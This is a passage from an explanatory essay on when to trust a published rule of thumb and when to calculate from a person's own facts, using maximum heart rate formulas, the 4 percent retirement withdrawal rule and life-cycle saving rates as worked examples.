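# Repeating a published rule of thumb or calculating from the user's own facts

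## Three ways to answer a question about someone's own situation

People ask language models many questions about money and health whose right answer depends on who is asking. A 64-year-old woman might want to know how much of her savings she can spend each year, and a man with failing kidneys might want to know whether his usual medication dose is still safe. For many such questions, some authority has published a rule of thumb that turns one or two facts into an answer, such as the advice to spend 4 percent of one's savings in the first year of retirement. A language model can repeat the rule, put the user's own facts into a longer published formula, such as those doctors use to estimate kidney function, or work out the answer from scratch. These answers can differ enough to matter, and it is hard to tell in advance which one to trust.

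The choice is easiest to study in a small case, a person's maximum heart rate, which anyone can measure directly.

### The rule that maximum heart rate is 220 minus age

Maximum heart rate is the highest number of beats per minute a person's heart can reach. Trainers set exercise intensity as a percentage of it, and some clinics end a treadmill test for heart disease once the patient reaches 85 percent of it. Measuring it requires exercising to exhaustion, so most people estimate it by subtracting their age from 220. Go Red for Women's *Target Heart Rates Chart*, a page from the American Heart Association's campaign for women, gives this rule and recommends 50 to 70 percent of the result for moderate exercise and 70 to 85 percent for vigorous exercise. It adds that the figures are averages.

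The rule goes back to a 1971 review of exercise and heart disease by Fox, Naughton and Haskell. William Haskell described its origin to Gina Kolata of The New York Times. Steinberg (2001) shared her article with an online discussion group in *True/False*. Haskell had collected results from about ten studies because he and Samuel Fox wanted to know how hard heart patients could exercise. On a flight to a medical meeting, they drew a line through the points and read off 200 beats a minute at age 20, 180 at 40 and 160 at 60. Fox then suggested subtracting age from 220.

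Robergs and Landwehr (2002), in *The Surprising History of the “HRmax=220-age” Equation*, went back to the 1971 review and found a figure with about 35 points. No line had been fitted to them statistically, and the legend said that "no single line will adequately represent the data". When Robergs and Landwehr fitted one, they got a maximum heart rate of 215.4 − 0.91 × age, with a typical error of 21 beats per minute. Haskell told Kolata that nobody had meant the 220 − age formula to govern people's training.

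Other formulas for maximal heart rate are better founded than 220 − age. Tanaka, Monahan and Seals (2001), in *Age-Predicted Maximal Heart Rate Revisited*, pooled 351 studies covering 18,712 healthy people and got 208 − 0.7 × age. They then tested 514 people in their own laboratory and got almost the same formula. *Age-predicted maximal heart rate in healthy subjects* (2013) reports 211 − 0.64 × age, based on 3,320 healthy adults in HUNT, a Norwegian population survey. For a person of 50, the three rules give 170, 173 and 179 beats per minute. At 70 they differ more, giving 150, 159 and 166.

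People of the same age differ in maximum heart rate by more than the lines differ from each other, so picking the best line does not solve the problem. Tanaka and colleagues found standard deviations of 7 to 11 beats, depending on age, and the Norwegian data scatter around their line with a standard error of 10.8. *Aerobic Capacity Reference Data in 3816 Healthy Men and Women 20–90 Years* (Loe, Rognmo and colleagues, 2013), which used the same survey, gives 177 ± 12 for men in their fifties and 176 ± 11 for women. The usual figure of "about 10 beats" is therefore right, or slightly low. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, 95 in 100 healthy Norwegians aged 50 have a maximum between 158 and 200. Two 50-year-olds with maximums of 160 and 195 would both get 170 from the rule of thumb.

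Only a measurement can tell those two people apart. Robergs and Landwehr put its accuracy at within 2 beats, provided the person truly reaches their limit. But *An exploratory study of maximal heart rate determination in endurance athletes* (Ausland, Kelemen and Seiler, 2026) cites earlier work in which a standard laboratory test of oxygen uptake stopped 5 or 6 beats short of the athletes' real maximum. NTNU's *Maximum Heart Rate Calculator*, the web page of the Norwegian university group behind the 211 formula, describes its result as a rough estimate and gives a better method, which is to warm up, run two hard four-minute intervals, then run a third until unable to continue.

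### Repeating, filling in and working out

Suppose a 50-year-old woman asks a language model what heart rate to aim for in vigorous exercise. If the model repeats the rule of thumb, it uses only her age and gives a maximum of 170 beats per minute and a target range of 119 to 145.

A published formula is an equation or score, issued by some authority, that uses more facts about the person than a rule of thumb does. *Predictive Equation for Peak Heart Rate and First Ventilatory Threshold Heart Rate* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for people with coronary heart disease, based on 14,465 exercise tests at 20 Chinese hospitals. It uses age, weight, resting heart rate, the type of diagnosis, and whether the patient takes beta-blockers, which are drugs that slow the heart. For a 57-year-old man who weighs 72 kilograms, has a resting heart rate of 84 and stable angina (chest pain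 on exertion), and takes a beta-blocker, the formula gives a peak heart rate of 136. Subtracting his age from 220 gives 163. Since 220 − age is also an equation, the difference between a rule of thumb and a published formula is one of degree.

A calculation from first principles starts from a stated goal, a description of how the thing works and the user's own facts. Suppose the woman of 50 mentions that her chest strap showed a heart rate of 186 beats per minute at the end of a hill race. Her maximum must then be at least 186, so 170 cannot be right, and her range for vigorous exercise is about 130 to 158, or a little higher. No authority issued this answer, and it depends on the strap having worked.

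A rule of thumb contains several decisions that its users rarely see. It has a reference case, meaning the person, period and purpose it was made for. The rule that estimates maximum heart rate as 220 − age was made for a doctor advising heart patients, with data mostly from people under 55, some of them smokers or already ill. A rule also has a goal, which determines how much error is tolerable. Robergs and Landwehr accept errors of up to 8 beats per minute for setting a training range, but want less than 3 when someone uses the maximum to estimate oxygen uptake. A rule may also have a safety margin that deliberately favours the less harmful mistake. The heart-rate rule has none, since its makers fitted it through the middle of the data, and which mistake is more harmful depends on the use. In a treadmill test, an estimate that is too low ends the test early and may miss disease, which Tanaka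 and colleagues worry about in older patients. For a heart patient in training, the danger is a target that is too high. A rule also has a date, in this case 1971, decades before the studies that filled in the older ages.

A calculation can go wrong differently, because its description of the world, its inputs and its arithmetic can each be wrong while the others are right. In the Chinese formula, the description includes the assumption that peak heart rate falls by a constant 0.58 beats with each year of age. The inputs are what the patient or the clinic reports. If the man of 57 takes his pulse just after climbing the stairs and reports 94 instead of 84, his answer rises by 0.69 × 10, or about 7 beats. This is input error, which comes from wrong or uncertain numbers. Leaving out the resting-rate term would be an arithmetic error and would lower the answer by 58 beats.

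### The error of each, in plain algebra

Let T be the true answer for a person and A the answer that person receives, so that the error is e = A − T. Over any group of people,

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e.

The first term on the right is the square of the bias, which is how far the answers are off in one direction on average. The second term measures how widely the errors spread around that average. The equation holds exactly for any way of answering, whether someone repeats a rule or does a long calculation.

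Martin, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory analysis of the accuracy of age-based maximal heart rate equations*, tested seven formulas on 230 healthy adults who had run to exhaustion on a treadmill. The table breaks down the errors they report for three of the formulas, and the errors of 220 − age among the Chinese heart patients.

| Rule and group | Bias (beats) | Bias squared | Variance | Typical error (beats) |
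|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 − age, healthy adults (Martin and colleagues) | +1.2 | 1 | 104 | 10.3 |
| 208 − 0.7 × age, same adults | +0.7 | 1 | 84 | 9.2 |
| 211 − 0.64 × age, same adults | +6.0 | 36 | 83 | 10.9 |
| 220 − age, heart patients (Zheng and colleagues) | +29.7 | 883 | 338 | 34.9 |

The old rule does fairly well for the healthy adults, partly by luck. It gives the same value as the formula of Tanaka and colleagues at age 40, and the group's average age was 38.5, so its errors for younger and older people largely cancel in the bias, though they still add to the variance. The Norwegian formula has the smallest variance of the three but ranks last because its predictions average 6 beats too high for this group. Martin and colleagues counted a heart rate near the age-predicted maximum as one sign of a valid test, which probably makes every formula look a little more accurate than it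 is.

For the heart patients, 220 − age is 30 beats too high on average, and bias makes up 72 percent of the squared error. This is misfit, the error a rule makes for a person who differs from its reference case. It is an unusual example because Fox and Haskell had heart patients in mind, but their data came largely from other people. The better-sourced formula, 208 − 0.7 × age, did worse here, with a typical error of 39 beats, because it gives a higher number at age 57. Some of the gap comes from the test itself, since the patients pedalled until symptoms or exhaustion stopped them, and some must have stopped before reaching their maximum heart rate. But that seems unlikely to explain all 30 beats. Misfit can also make a rule's estimate too low, as it did for 4,375 endurance athletes who reported their own maxima to Ausland and colleagues, where 220 − age was 5.8 beats too low on average.

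For the heart patients, the published formula cuts the typical error from 35 beats to 15, although its makers fitted it to patients from the same hospitals, which makes it look more accurate than it is. For healthy people, extra facts improve the prediction very little. In *HR Max Prediction Based on Age, Body Composition, Fitness Level, Testing Modality*, a study of 3,374 active Polish adults, adding fitness, body mass and other facts to age raised the share of variation explained only from 19 to 22 percent.

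Now take one person. A rule gives that person the same answer every time, so repetition adds no variance and the whole error is the misfit, m. The squared error is m². A calculation has more parts:

expected squared error ≈ d² + k²s² + pS².

Here d is the error that would remain even with perfect inputs and arithmetic, because the description of the world is incomplete. The typical error in an input is s, and k is how far the answer moves when that input changes by one unit. Each uncertain input has its own such term. The last term covers slips, where p is the chance of one and S is its size. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The calculation is the better choice when this sum is smaller than m². For a group, one compares the averages.

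A calculation can be more accurate than the rule for one group and less accurate for another. Suppose that one calculation in 20 contains a slip worth 50 beats, which adds 0.05 × 50² = 125 to the expected squared error. For the heart patients, the formula's own leftover error contributes about 227, and a resting pulse that is typically off by 10 beats contributes 48. The total is 400, against 1,221 for the rule. For the healthy adults, if the Polish result holds, the extra facts reduce the rule's squared error of 106 by about 4 percent, to 101. Adding the same slips brings the calculation's error to 226, more than twice the rule's. The slip rate is invented, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. A rule's error comes mainly from misfit, which careful repetition cannot reduce. A calculation removes some of the misfit but adds input error and slips, so it is worth doing when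 the rule fits poorly.

There are two reasons to expect a language model to favor the rule, though neither shows how often it does. The first is that training adjusts a model to predict its training text, and a short rule that textbooks, gym charts and heart-rate monitors have repeated for fifty years must appear there far more often than a seven-term equation for Chinese cardiac patients. The copies also tend to omit the reference case. Robergs and Landwehr list 18 textbooks that contain the heart-rate rule; 13 of them, including one of Robergs's own, cite no source for it, and none of the other five cites the 1971 review. The second reason is that users often type only one sentence with their age in it. A model that calculates from that sentence has to guess the rest, and in the Chinese formula a wrong guess about the diagnosis can change the result by 12 beats per minute. The model could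 instead ask for the missing facts, as the calculator on NTNU's page does with a box to tick for anyone who takes beta-blockers.

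## The 4 percent rule for retirement spending

Under the 4 percent rule, a retiree spends 4 percent of their savings in the first year, then raises that dollar amount each year with inflation. Someone with $600,000 would spend $24,000 in the first year. If prices then rose by 3 percent, they would spend $24,720 in the second year, even if their investments had lost a quarter of their value. No one can know in advance how much a retiree can safely spend, because that depends on investment returns over the coming decades and on how long the retiree lives.

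### How the worst starting year set the figure

William Bengen, a financial planner in California, published the research behind the rule in 1994. According to *The 4% Rule* (Scott, Sharpe and Watson, 2008), many planners until then had entered an average return into a mortgage calculator to work out yearly spending. Others had no clear method. In *Bill Bengen*, a Morningstar podcast interview, Bengen recalls asking fellow advisers in San Diego what they did and getting answers that were "all over the map".

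Because returns vary from year to year, Bengen used the actual record of US returns and inflation instead of an average. He imagined a person who retired on 1 January 1926 with half their savings in shares of large US companies and half in medium-term government bonds. Each year this person withdrew the same amount, adjusted for inflation, and then moved money between stocks and bonds to restore the even split. Bengen looked for the highest first-year withdrawal that would have made the savings last 30 years, and repeated the exercise for every starting year up to 1976. The lowest of the 51 results was 4.15 percent. According to Bankrate's *The 4% rule is so 1994* (2025), a publication rounded it down to 4, and the rounded figure remained in use.

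The rule uses the rate that was safe for the unluckiest retiree in the historical record, so all the others could have spent more. In Bengen's latest calculations, which cover about 400 starting dates, the safe first-year rate ranges from 4.7 percent for someone who retired in October 1968 to 16.2 percent for someone who retired in July 1932, with an average of 7.1 percent. People who retired in the late 1960s faced falling stock prices and high inflation early in retirement, while most of their savings were still at stake.

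Even a historical worst case involves some judgement. In *Conserving Client Portfolios During Retirement, Part III* (1997), Bengen explains that he filled in average returns for years that had not happened yet, so the results for the last ten of his 51 retirees depend partly on assumed returns. He also added retirements beginning in April, July and October, for 201 starting dates in all. One of those dates, 1 October 1929, sharply lowered the safe rate for portfolios with more than 65 percent in stocks. Bengen advised planners to tell clients about that case but recommend ignoring it, because he thought a 90 percent fall in stocks was unlikely to happen again in their lifetime. He may well be right, but the rule appeals to people because it has never failed, and that record depends on which failures he counts.

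Bengen has since raised the figure, mostly by changing the investments in his hypothetical retirees' portfolios. Small-company stocks had returned 12.6 percent a year over 70 years, against 10.5 percent for large-company stocks, and adding them raised the rule to 4.5 percent in 2006. Oswego County Business' *The 4% Rule for Retirement Gets an Update. Here's The New Formula* lists the portfolio he used for his 2025 book, *A Richer Retirement*. It has 11 percent in each of five kinds of stock, including large US, very small US and foreign companies, with 40 percent in government bonds and 5 percent in cash. With this portfolio, the withdrawal rate that survived the worst case rose to 4.7 percent.

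A retiree who owns one fund of large US companies and one bond fund does not hold that portfolio, so the old figure fits better. There is also some doubt about small companies' higher returns. In his 1997 article, Bengen reports the argument that their whole advantage came from the years 1974 to 1983, when they returned 35 percent a year. In the Morningstar interview, he concedes that private investors may now buy the best small companies before the public can.

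### The Trinity study and what its copies left out

Much of the rule's fame comes from *Retirement Savings* (1998), by Cooley, Hubbard and Walz, three finance professors at Trinity University in Texas. They calculated how often each withdrawal rate would have succeeded, whereas Bengen had looked for the highest rate that never failed. They tested rates from 3 to 12 percent, periods from 15 to 30 years and five mixes of stocks and bonds, using US returns from 1926 to 1995. The table gives their results for 30-year periods with withdrawals that rise with inflation.

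| Share in stocks | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 95 | 85 | 68 |
| 75% | 100 | 98 | 83 | 68 |
| 50% | 100 | 95 | 76 | 51 |
| 25% | 100 | 71 | 27 | 20 |
| 0% | 80 | 20 | 17 | 12 |

Each entry is the percentage of past periods in which the money lasted. The data contain 41 periods of 30 years, so 95 percent means the money ran out in two of them. Bengen had found no failures at 4 percent, most likely because he used medium-term government bonds and the professors used long-term corporate ones. The bottom rows show that a cautious retiree who held no stocks and followed the 4 percent rule would have run out of money in four periods out of five.

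These percentages look more exact than they are. Two neighbouring 30-year periods share 29 of their years, and 70 years of data contain only two full 30-year periods that don't overlap. Scott and colleagues also criticize success rates calculated from overlapping periods for this reason.

Cooley and colleagues wrote that no single withdrawal rate suits every investor, that retirees would probably have to adjust as they went along, and that choosing a rate is "not a matter of contract but rather a matter of planning". Others who repeated the number mostly left out these warnings. Scott and colleagues surveyed brokers, fund companies, newspapers and retirement groups in 2008 and found the 4 percent rule nearly everywhere, credited more often to unnamed experts than to Bengen or the Trinity study. Some sources also changed the rule. The fund company T. Rowe Price told retirees to raise their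 withdrawals by 3 percent every year instead of by the rate of inflation, which would have left people much poorer in the 1970s.

### Other authorities, other numbers

The investment research firm Morningstar has published an updated withdrawal rate every year since 2021. According to its report *The State of Retirement Income* (2025), its analysts forecast returns and inflation instead of replaying history, generate 1,000 possible 30-year futures from the forecasts, and look for the highest withdrawal rate that leaves money at the end in at least 900 of them. The result was 3.3 percent in 2021, then 3.8, 4.0, 3.7 and, in 2025, 3.9. *Why Starting Safe Withdrawal Rates Are Looking Better for 2027 Retirees* (Arnott, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 4.1 percent in December 2026 for a portfolio with 40 percent in stocks.

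Most of the latest rise comes from bond yields. The forecast return on investment-grade bonds rose from 4.64 to 5.49 percent in a year, while expected stock returns fell slightly. The 2025 rise had less to do with markets, because Morningstar's forecasters had changed their method. The old method would have given 3.6 percent for an even mix of stocks and bonds, so the headline figure would have fallen.

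These figures are for people who are just retiring. Benz (2026), in *Morningstar’s Safe Withdrawal Rate Went Up. Should You Change Your Retirement Spending?*, warns existing retirees against moving their spending to the new rate each December. Someone who began in 2022 with $33,000 from $1 million should keep adjusting that $33,000. A language model that quotes the latest figure to a person five years into retirement would be repeating the number correctly and giving the wrong advice. (The next section reports how often language models stay at or below 4 percent.)

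Bengen has published several figures. ThinkAdvisor's *Father of 4% Rule Shares 8 Steps to Finding the Right Retirement* (2025) reports that he raised his figure to 4.7 percent in 2020, lowered it to 4.4 or 4.5 in 2022, and by 2025 was recommending around 5.5 for people retiring then, because he regards 4.7 as a worst case that they were not facing. He gave the Morningstar interviewers a figure of about 5.8 percent for a person with 65 percent in stocks and a 35-year plan.

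He gets these higher numbers by asking for more facts, which makes his method much closer to a published formula than to a rule of thumb. His book lists eight choices, including the length of the plan, taxes, the mix of investments and any money meant for heirs. It then adds two facts about the world, how expensive stocks are and how much inflation to expect.

The most pessimistic estimate comes from economists who doubt that US history is a fair sample. Anarkulova, Cederburg and colleagues (2025), in *The safe withdrawal rate*, collected returns from 38 developed countries and found that a 65-year-old couple who accept a 5 percent chance of running out of money can withdraw only 2.31 percent (2.26 in the working paper). According to Investment Advisor (2022), a trade magazine, a 2010 study by the retirement researcher Wade Pfau showed the 4 percent rule failing in 13 of 17 countries. Pfau's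 *Is the 4 Percent Rule Too Low or Too High?* says the rule did much worse in other countries than in the US, except in Canada.

For a person with $600,000, the estimates come to this:

| Estimate | Returns used | Length of plan | Meaning of "safe" | First-year rate | First-year spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengen, 1994 | US history, two assets | 30 years | never failed | 4.15% | $24,900 |
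| Bengen, 2025 | History, seven assets | 30 years | never failed | 4.7% | $28,200 |
| Morningstar, 2021 | Forecasts | 30 years | 90% chance | 3.3% | $19,800 |
| Morningstar, 2026 | Forecasts | 30 years | 90% chance | 4.1% | $24,600 |
| Anarkulova and colleagues | History of 38 countries | A couple's lifetime from 65 | 95% chance | 2.31% | $13,900 |

Some of the differences between the published rates are easy to trace. When Morningstar's analysts used historical returns instead of forecasts in their 2025 simulation, the rate for an even mix of stocks and bonds rose by about half a percentage point, to 4.4 percent. Investment fees of 1 percent a year lower the 2025 rate from 3.9 to 3.4 percent. The risk of running out of money that a retiree accepts matters more. In Bengen's 1997 article, a retiree who wanted 5 percent instead of 4.1 had a 70 percent chance of making the money last, or 90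 percent if the portfolio included small-company stocks.

The gap between 4 and 2.31 percent is harder to judge. The United States had an unusually good twentieth century, and a person retiring now cannot know whether the next 30 years will resemble that record or the broader one, which includes countries that went through wars and very high inflation. More data will not settle this soon, because new 30-year periods take decades to observe. For an American with cheap index funds, Morningstar's figure seems the most sensible starting point, because it uses the bond yields available to new retirees. The 38-country figure is a good reason to specify which risks a higher rate protects against when calling it safe.

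### Working it out for a particular person

All but one of these estimates assume a plan of about 30 years or a couple of 65. For anyone else it is easy to do a simple calculation from first principles. Suppose savings earn a steady return r above inflation and have to last n years, with a withdrawal at the end of each year and nothing left over. One dollar paid out in year k requires 1/(1 + r)^k dollars today. Adding these up over n years gives (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r, which is the price today of an income of one dollar a year. The share of savings that a person can spend each year is one divided by that price:

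spending rate = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

At a 2 percent annual return, an income of $1 a year for 30 years costs a little less than $22.40. Savings of $600,000 therefore buy about $26,800 a year in today's money, or 4.5 percent of the savings. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths and returns.

| Length of plan | 1% return | 2% return | 3% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $33,200 (5.5%) | $36,700 (6.1%) | $40,300 (6.7%) |
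| 30 years | $23,200 (3.9%) | $26,800 (4.5%) | $30,600 (5.1%) |
| 50 years | $15,300 (2.6%) | $19,100 (3.2%) | $23,300 (3.9%) |

The rule gives $24,000 in all of these cases. For a 75-year-old who plans to 95, that is $12,700 a year less than the formula gives at a 2 percent return. For someone who stops work at 45 and plans to 95, it is $4,900 a year too much, and at the same return the money would run out after 35 years, at age 80. Professionals' more elaborate simulations show the same pattern. Benz says that a retiree planning for 20 years can reasonably start above 5 percent, and Sagalow (2026), in *Researchers challenge the 4% retirement rule with a 'flexible 3%' alternative*, reports on two researchers who want a lower and more flexible rate for long retirements.

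To calculate, the user has to supply a return, and nobody knows what it will be. If the true figure is 2 percent and the user enters 1 or 3, the answer is wrong by $3,400 to $4,200, whatever the length of the plan. For the 75-year-old, the rule is off by $12,700, so calculating with a return that is a percentage point off still gives a much better answer. For the 45-year-old, the two errors are close, at $4,900 for the rule and roughly $4,000 for the calculation. For a 30-year plan, which is the rule's reference case, the rule is off by only $2,800, and a user who cannot guess the return to within a percentage point might as well use it.

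A language model can improve its answer more by asking how long the money has to last than by finding the newest published rate. On $600,000, Morningstar's lowest and highest rates since 2021 differ by $4,800 a year, while changing the plan from 20 to 50 years changes annual spending by $17,600.

Of the many things the formula leaves out, the most serious is the order of returns. Suppose two people each start with $600,000 and withdraw $26,800 a year, adjusted for inflation. Both earn an average of 2 percent above inflation, but the first earns nothing for ten years and then 3 percent for twenty, while the second earns 3 percent for twenty years and then nothing for ten. The first runs out of money in year 26, while the second still has about $96,000 after 30 years. Early losses do more damage because the retiree has to sell investments to live on, and the investments sold can't gain value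 for the retiree when the market recovers. Bengen's method accounts for this, which is the main thing his research added to the mortgage calculators.

The formula also ignores pensions, including Social Security, the US state pension. Someone whose pension covers rent and food can respond to a bad decade in the stock market by taking fewer holidays, so the same withdrawal is much less dangerous for them than for someone with no other income. The formula ignores taxes too, although Bengen puts the safe rate for a taxable account 10 to 20 percent below that for a tax-deferred one. Retirees also have to guess n, because nobody knows how long they will live. Bengen suggests adding 25 to 35 percent to one's life expectancy, which reduces the risk of running out of money in old age but lowers income in every earlier year.

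A retiree can make the formula's assumptions nearly true by buying a "ladder" of TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, with one batch maturing each year. This fixes the return in advance, so market falls and the order of returns can't hurt the plan. According to Morningstar, a 30-year ladder supported withdrawals of 4.5 percent in September 2025, almost exactly what the formula gives at a 2 percent return. Morningstar's figure for a mix of stocks and bonds at the time was 3.9 percent, with a 10 percent chance of failure. But the ladder pays nothing from year 31 on and leaves nothing to heirs.

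### Spending that follows the market

The 4 percent rule doesn't take new information into account, so a retiree who follows it keeps spending as before even if the portfolio halves. Several other rules adjust the amount each year, which allows a higher initial withdrawal.

The simplest alternative to the 4 percent rule is to withdraw a constant percentage of whatever the savings are worth that year. The savings never quite run out, because each withdrawal takes only part of what is left, but the retiree's income rises and falls with the portfolio. Bengen points out that in a year like 2008 an account might fall by 30 percent, and the next withdrawal would fall with it. Someone living on $34,200 would have to manage on $23,900, which people with rent to pay often cannot do. The endowment method, which universities use, reduces these swings by taking a percentage of the portfolio's average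 value over ten years. A method from the fund company Vanguard limits how much spending can rise or fall from one year to the next, as Morningstar explains in its guide to withdrawal research.

In Morningstar's 2025 tests, two flexible methods allowed a first-year withdrawal of 5.7 percent, or $34,200 on $600,000. 401(k) Specialist's *Flexible Strategies Can Surge Starting Safe Retirement Withdrawals* reports a starting rate of 5.2 percent for a "guardrails" method, which cuts spending after poor markets and raises it after good ones. These rates are not directly comparable with the 3.9 percent safe rate, at which the same purchasing power will probably last for 30 years, because they set only the first year's income and later years may bring less.

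Another alternative comes from US tax law, which makes owners of many retirement accounts withdraw a minimum amount each year from their early seventies. To calculate that minimum, they use a table of divisors published by the tax authority. At 73, the owner divides the balance by 26.5, which gives 3.8 percent. At 90, the divisor is 12.2 and the share is 8.2 percent. The table exists to collect tax, but unlike the 4 percent rule, it bases withdrawals on the current value of the savings and lets people spend a larger share as they have fewer years left. In a study for Boston College's retirement research centre, Wei Sun and Anthony Webb compared several spending rules with a theoretically optimal plan and found that the tax table did better than a fixed 4 percent of initial savings. The table is also almost as easy to use, because people need only their age and balance.

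### The economists' objection

Scott, Sharpe and Watson object to funding a steady income with volatile investments. (Sharpe won a Nobel prize for his work on how markets price risk, and founded the advice firm where the other two worked.) They simulated 30-year retirements in a simple economy with two assets. A risk-free bond paid 2 percent above inflation, and a market portfolio of about 60 percent stocks had an average return of 6 percent with a standard deviation of 12 percent. A retiree who put everything into the market portfolio and followed the 4 percent rule ran short in 5.7 percent of the simulations.

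That failure rate is close to what earlier studies had found. In most simulated futures, the retiree ends with money that the plan never allows anyone to spend. Scott and colleagues added to the earlier work by pricing the right to this leftover money, using the methods traders use to price options. It was worth 18.8 percent of the initial savings, or about $113,000 on $600,000.

A second loss is smaller and less obvious. Whether the 4 percent rule fails depends on the order of returns, so it sometimes fails in good times and succeeds in bad ones. For a retiree withdrawing 4.46 percent, the economists show one future in which the market grew by only 0.21 percent a year and the last year's income arrived in full, and another in which it grew by 6.92 percent a year and the retiree had nothing left. Income that arrives in bad times is expensive to buy because everyone wants it then. A plan that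 failed equally often, but only when the market had done worst, would therefore cost less. The saving is 2.5 percent of the initial wealth under the 4 percent rule. Avoiding both losses would let a retiree buy the same chances of the same income for $78.70 instead of $100, or spend 27 percent more.

The third loss depends on the person. Scott and colleagues ask what a retiree who planned to spend $40,000 a year would do after losing a fifth of the portfolio in the first year. Most people would presumably cut back a little for the rest of their lives. Under the rule, they would change nothing until the money was gone. Some planners did give that advice. The economists cite one who told a couple after the stock market fall of 2000 to 2002 that withdrawing 6 or even 7 percent of their shrunken savings was fine. McQuarrie (2025), in *The 4-Percent Rule Was Never Failproof*, makes the related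 complaint that no mix of investments can reliably sustain fixed withdrawals when conditions are bad.

How much of this counts as waste depends on what people want. The 18.8 percent is a loss only to someone who gets nothing from leaving money behind. For a parent it may be an inheritance, and for a person who lives to 100 it pays for the last five years. The 2.5 percent is a real loss for anyone who cares only about how likely each level of income is, but recovering it means trading options for each year of retirement or constantly buying and selling investments to copy their effect, and few 70-year-olds will do either. The figures also assume a safe return of 2 percent. When inflation-linked bonds pay nothing above inflation, a guaranteed 30-year income is one thirtieth of the savings, or $20,000 a year on $600,000. The rule's $24,000 looks more reasonable by that comparison.

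The usual defence of the rule is that many retirees fear running out of money far more than dying with some left. Bengen told Bankrate that it is "really designed for only the most conservative person". A fixed, cautious amount suits such people because it is easy to remember and needs no forecast. It also spares them from deciding how much to cut during a market crash, whereas a flexible plan works only if the retiree makes those cuts.

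This defence is weaker than it sounds. A person who cannot accept running out of money should not rely on stocks when a bond ladder pays more than 4 percent, and could add an annuity, an insurance contract that pays an income for life, to cover the years after the ladder ends. If Anarkulova and colleagues are right about the risks, 4 percent is not especially cautious. The rule suits someone who dislikes changing plans, wants to leave something to heirs if markets allow, and could live on a pension if the savings run out.

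## How much to save each year

The 4 percent rule starts from the savings a person has at retirement. A well-known rule of thumb for building those savings is to put aside 10 to 15 percent of income every year, starting with the first job. Economists use a different method and may conclude that a 25-year-old should save nothing.

### What the popular books advise

In *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors*, Choi (2022) compared the 50 most popular personal finance books on Goodreads with the recommendations of economic theory. Of the 45 books that discuss saving, 21 recommend saving the same share of income at every age. Most of these recommend between 10 and 15 percent, though two recommend at least half. Choi names no original study behind this range comparable to Bengen's work on withdrawals. As early as 1926, the narrator of George Clason's *The Richest Man in Babylon*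 saved an extra tenth of his income and hardly missed it.

The books give two main reasons for saving at a steady rate, compound interest and habit. Thirty-one explain that early savings have the most time to earn compound interest. Sixteen repeat Clason's advice to "pay yourself first", which means moving a fixed share of each pay cheque into a separate account before spending anything.

The rule uses very few facts about the reader. Only one of the 21 books adjusts the rate for what the reader has already saved, so a 40-year-old with $300,000 gets the same rate as one with no savings. Only four books tell readers to count Social Security, although it replaced 64 percent of final earnings for the median person who began claiming it in their mid-sixties in 2005. Nine books come closer to a calculation by starting from the wealth a reader will need at retirement and working back to a yearly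 amount.

### Evening out spending instead of saving

Economists use the life cycle model to calculate how much to consume, save and invest at each age. *Optimal retirement consumption with a stochastic force of mortality* (2012) traces it to work by Irving Fisher in 1930 and by Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg in 1954. The model assumes that an extra $1,000 matters more in a lean year than in a rich one, so moving money from rich years to lean ones makes a person better off until the years are about equal.

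Winter, Schlafmann and Rodepeter (2011), in *Rules of Thumb in Life-Cycle Saving Decisions*, give a standard version. In slightly simplified notation, a person chooses spending C for each remaining year t so as to maximise

expected sum of βᵗ × (chance of being alive in year t) × u(C),

where u(C) = C^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ) measures how much good a year's spending does. The discount factor β is the weight on next year's well-being relative to this year's, so an impatient person has a β below 1. The number γ, called risk aversion, sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. Savings A change from one year to the next according to

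next year's A = (1 + r) × (A + income − C),

where r is the interest rate, and A may never fall below zero, because the person cannot borrow.

Under the best plan, spending a dollar this year does as much good as saving it and spending it, with interest, next year. If nothing is uncertain and interest just makes up for impatience, spending is the same every year, and saving is whatever income is left over. Since most people earn little when young, more in middle age and little after they retire, they should save little or nothing at first, save a lot in midlife, and spend their savings in retirement.

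### A worked example

Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year for 10 years and $80,000 a year for the next 30, then lives for 20 years in retirement. Assume she has no pension and her savings earn no interest. She earns $2.8 million in total, enough to spend about $46,700 a year for 60 years. She would have to borrow to spend that much from the start. If she cannot, the best she can do is spend her whole $40,000 in each of the first 10 years and spread the later $2.4 million evenly over the remaining 50. That gives her $48,000 a year, so from year 11 until she retires she has to save $32,000 of her $80,000, or 40 percent.

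If she saves 15 percent throughout, she retires with $420,000. That pays $21,000 a year, compared with the $68,000 a year she spends just before retiring.

| Plan | First 10 years | Next 30 years | Retirement | Equally good steady spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% every year | $34,000 | $68,000 | $21,000 | $40,900 |
| Save a third every year | $26,700 | $53,300 | $46,700 | $45,400 |
| Save nothing, then 40% | $40,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | $46,600 |

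The last column uses γ = 1, the case where a 1 percent change in spending matters equally at every level. Each plan is then as good as spending the geometric mean of its 60 yearly amounts every year. The 15 percent saver is 12 percent worse off than the woman who evens out her spending. With γ = 2, which makes years of low spending count for more, the 15 percent saver is almost a quarter worse off.

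Most of that loss comes from the level of the rate. Saving a constant third, the best constant rate for her when γ = 1, loses her only about 2 percent, even though it squeezes her early years. In this example, the books' critics are right to object to the number, but their objection to keeping it constant matters only slightly. *Optimal Rules of Thumb for Consumption and Portfolio Choice* (Love, 2013) studies the general problem of finding the best rule among simple ones.

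The 15 percent rule works much better if she has a pension. With a pension of $30,000 a year, saving 15 percent lets her spend $51,000 a year in retirement. The best plan without borrowing is to save nothing for ten years and then 25 percent, which gives her $60,000 a year to spend. On the same measure as before, the 15 percent rule leaves her only about 2 percent worse off than that plan. Earning interest also helps. If she has no pension but earns 2 percent above inflation, saving 15 percent lets her spend $37,000 a year in retirement, and at 3 percent she can spend $49,600. The rate she needs to save from year 11 to even out her spending falls from 40 percent to 29 percent with the 2 percent return and 24 percent with the 3 percent return.

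The rule suits someone who will have a decent pension or good investment returns, and preferably both, though this is seldom explained in the books. A self-employed person in a country with a small state pension is in a very different position.

### When income is uncertain

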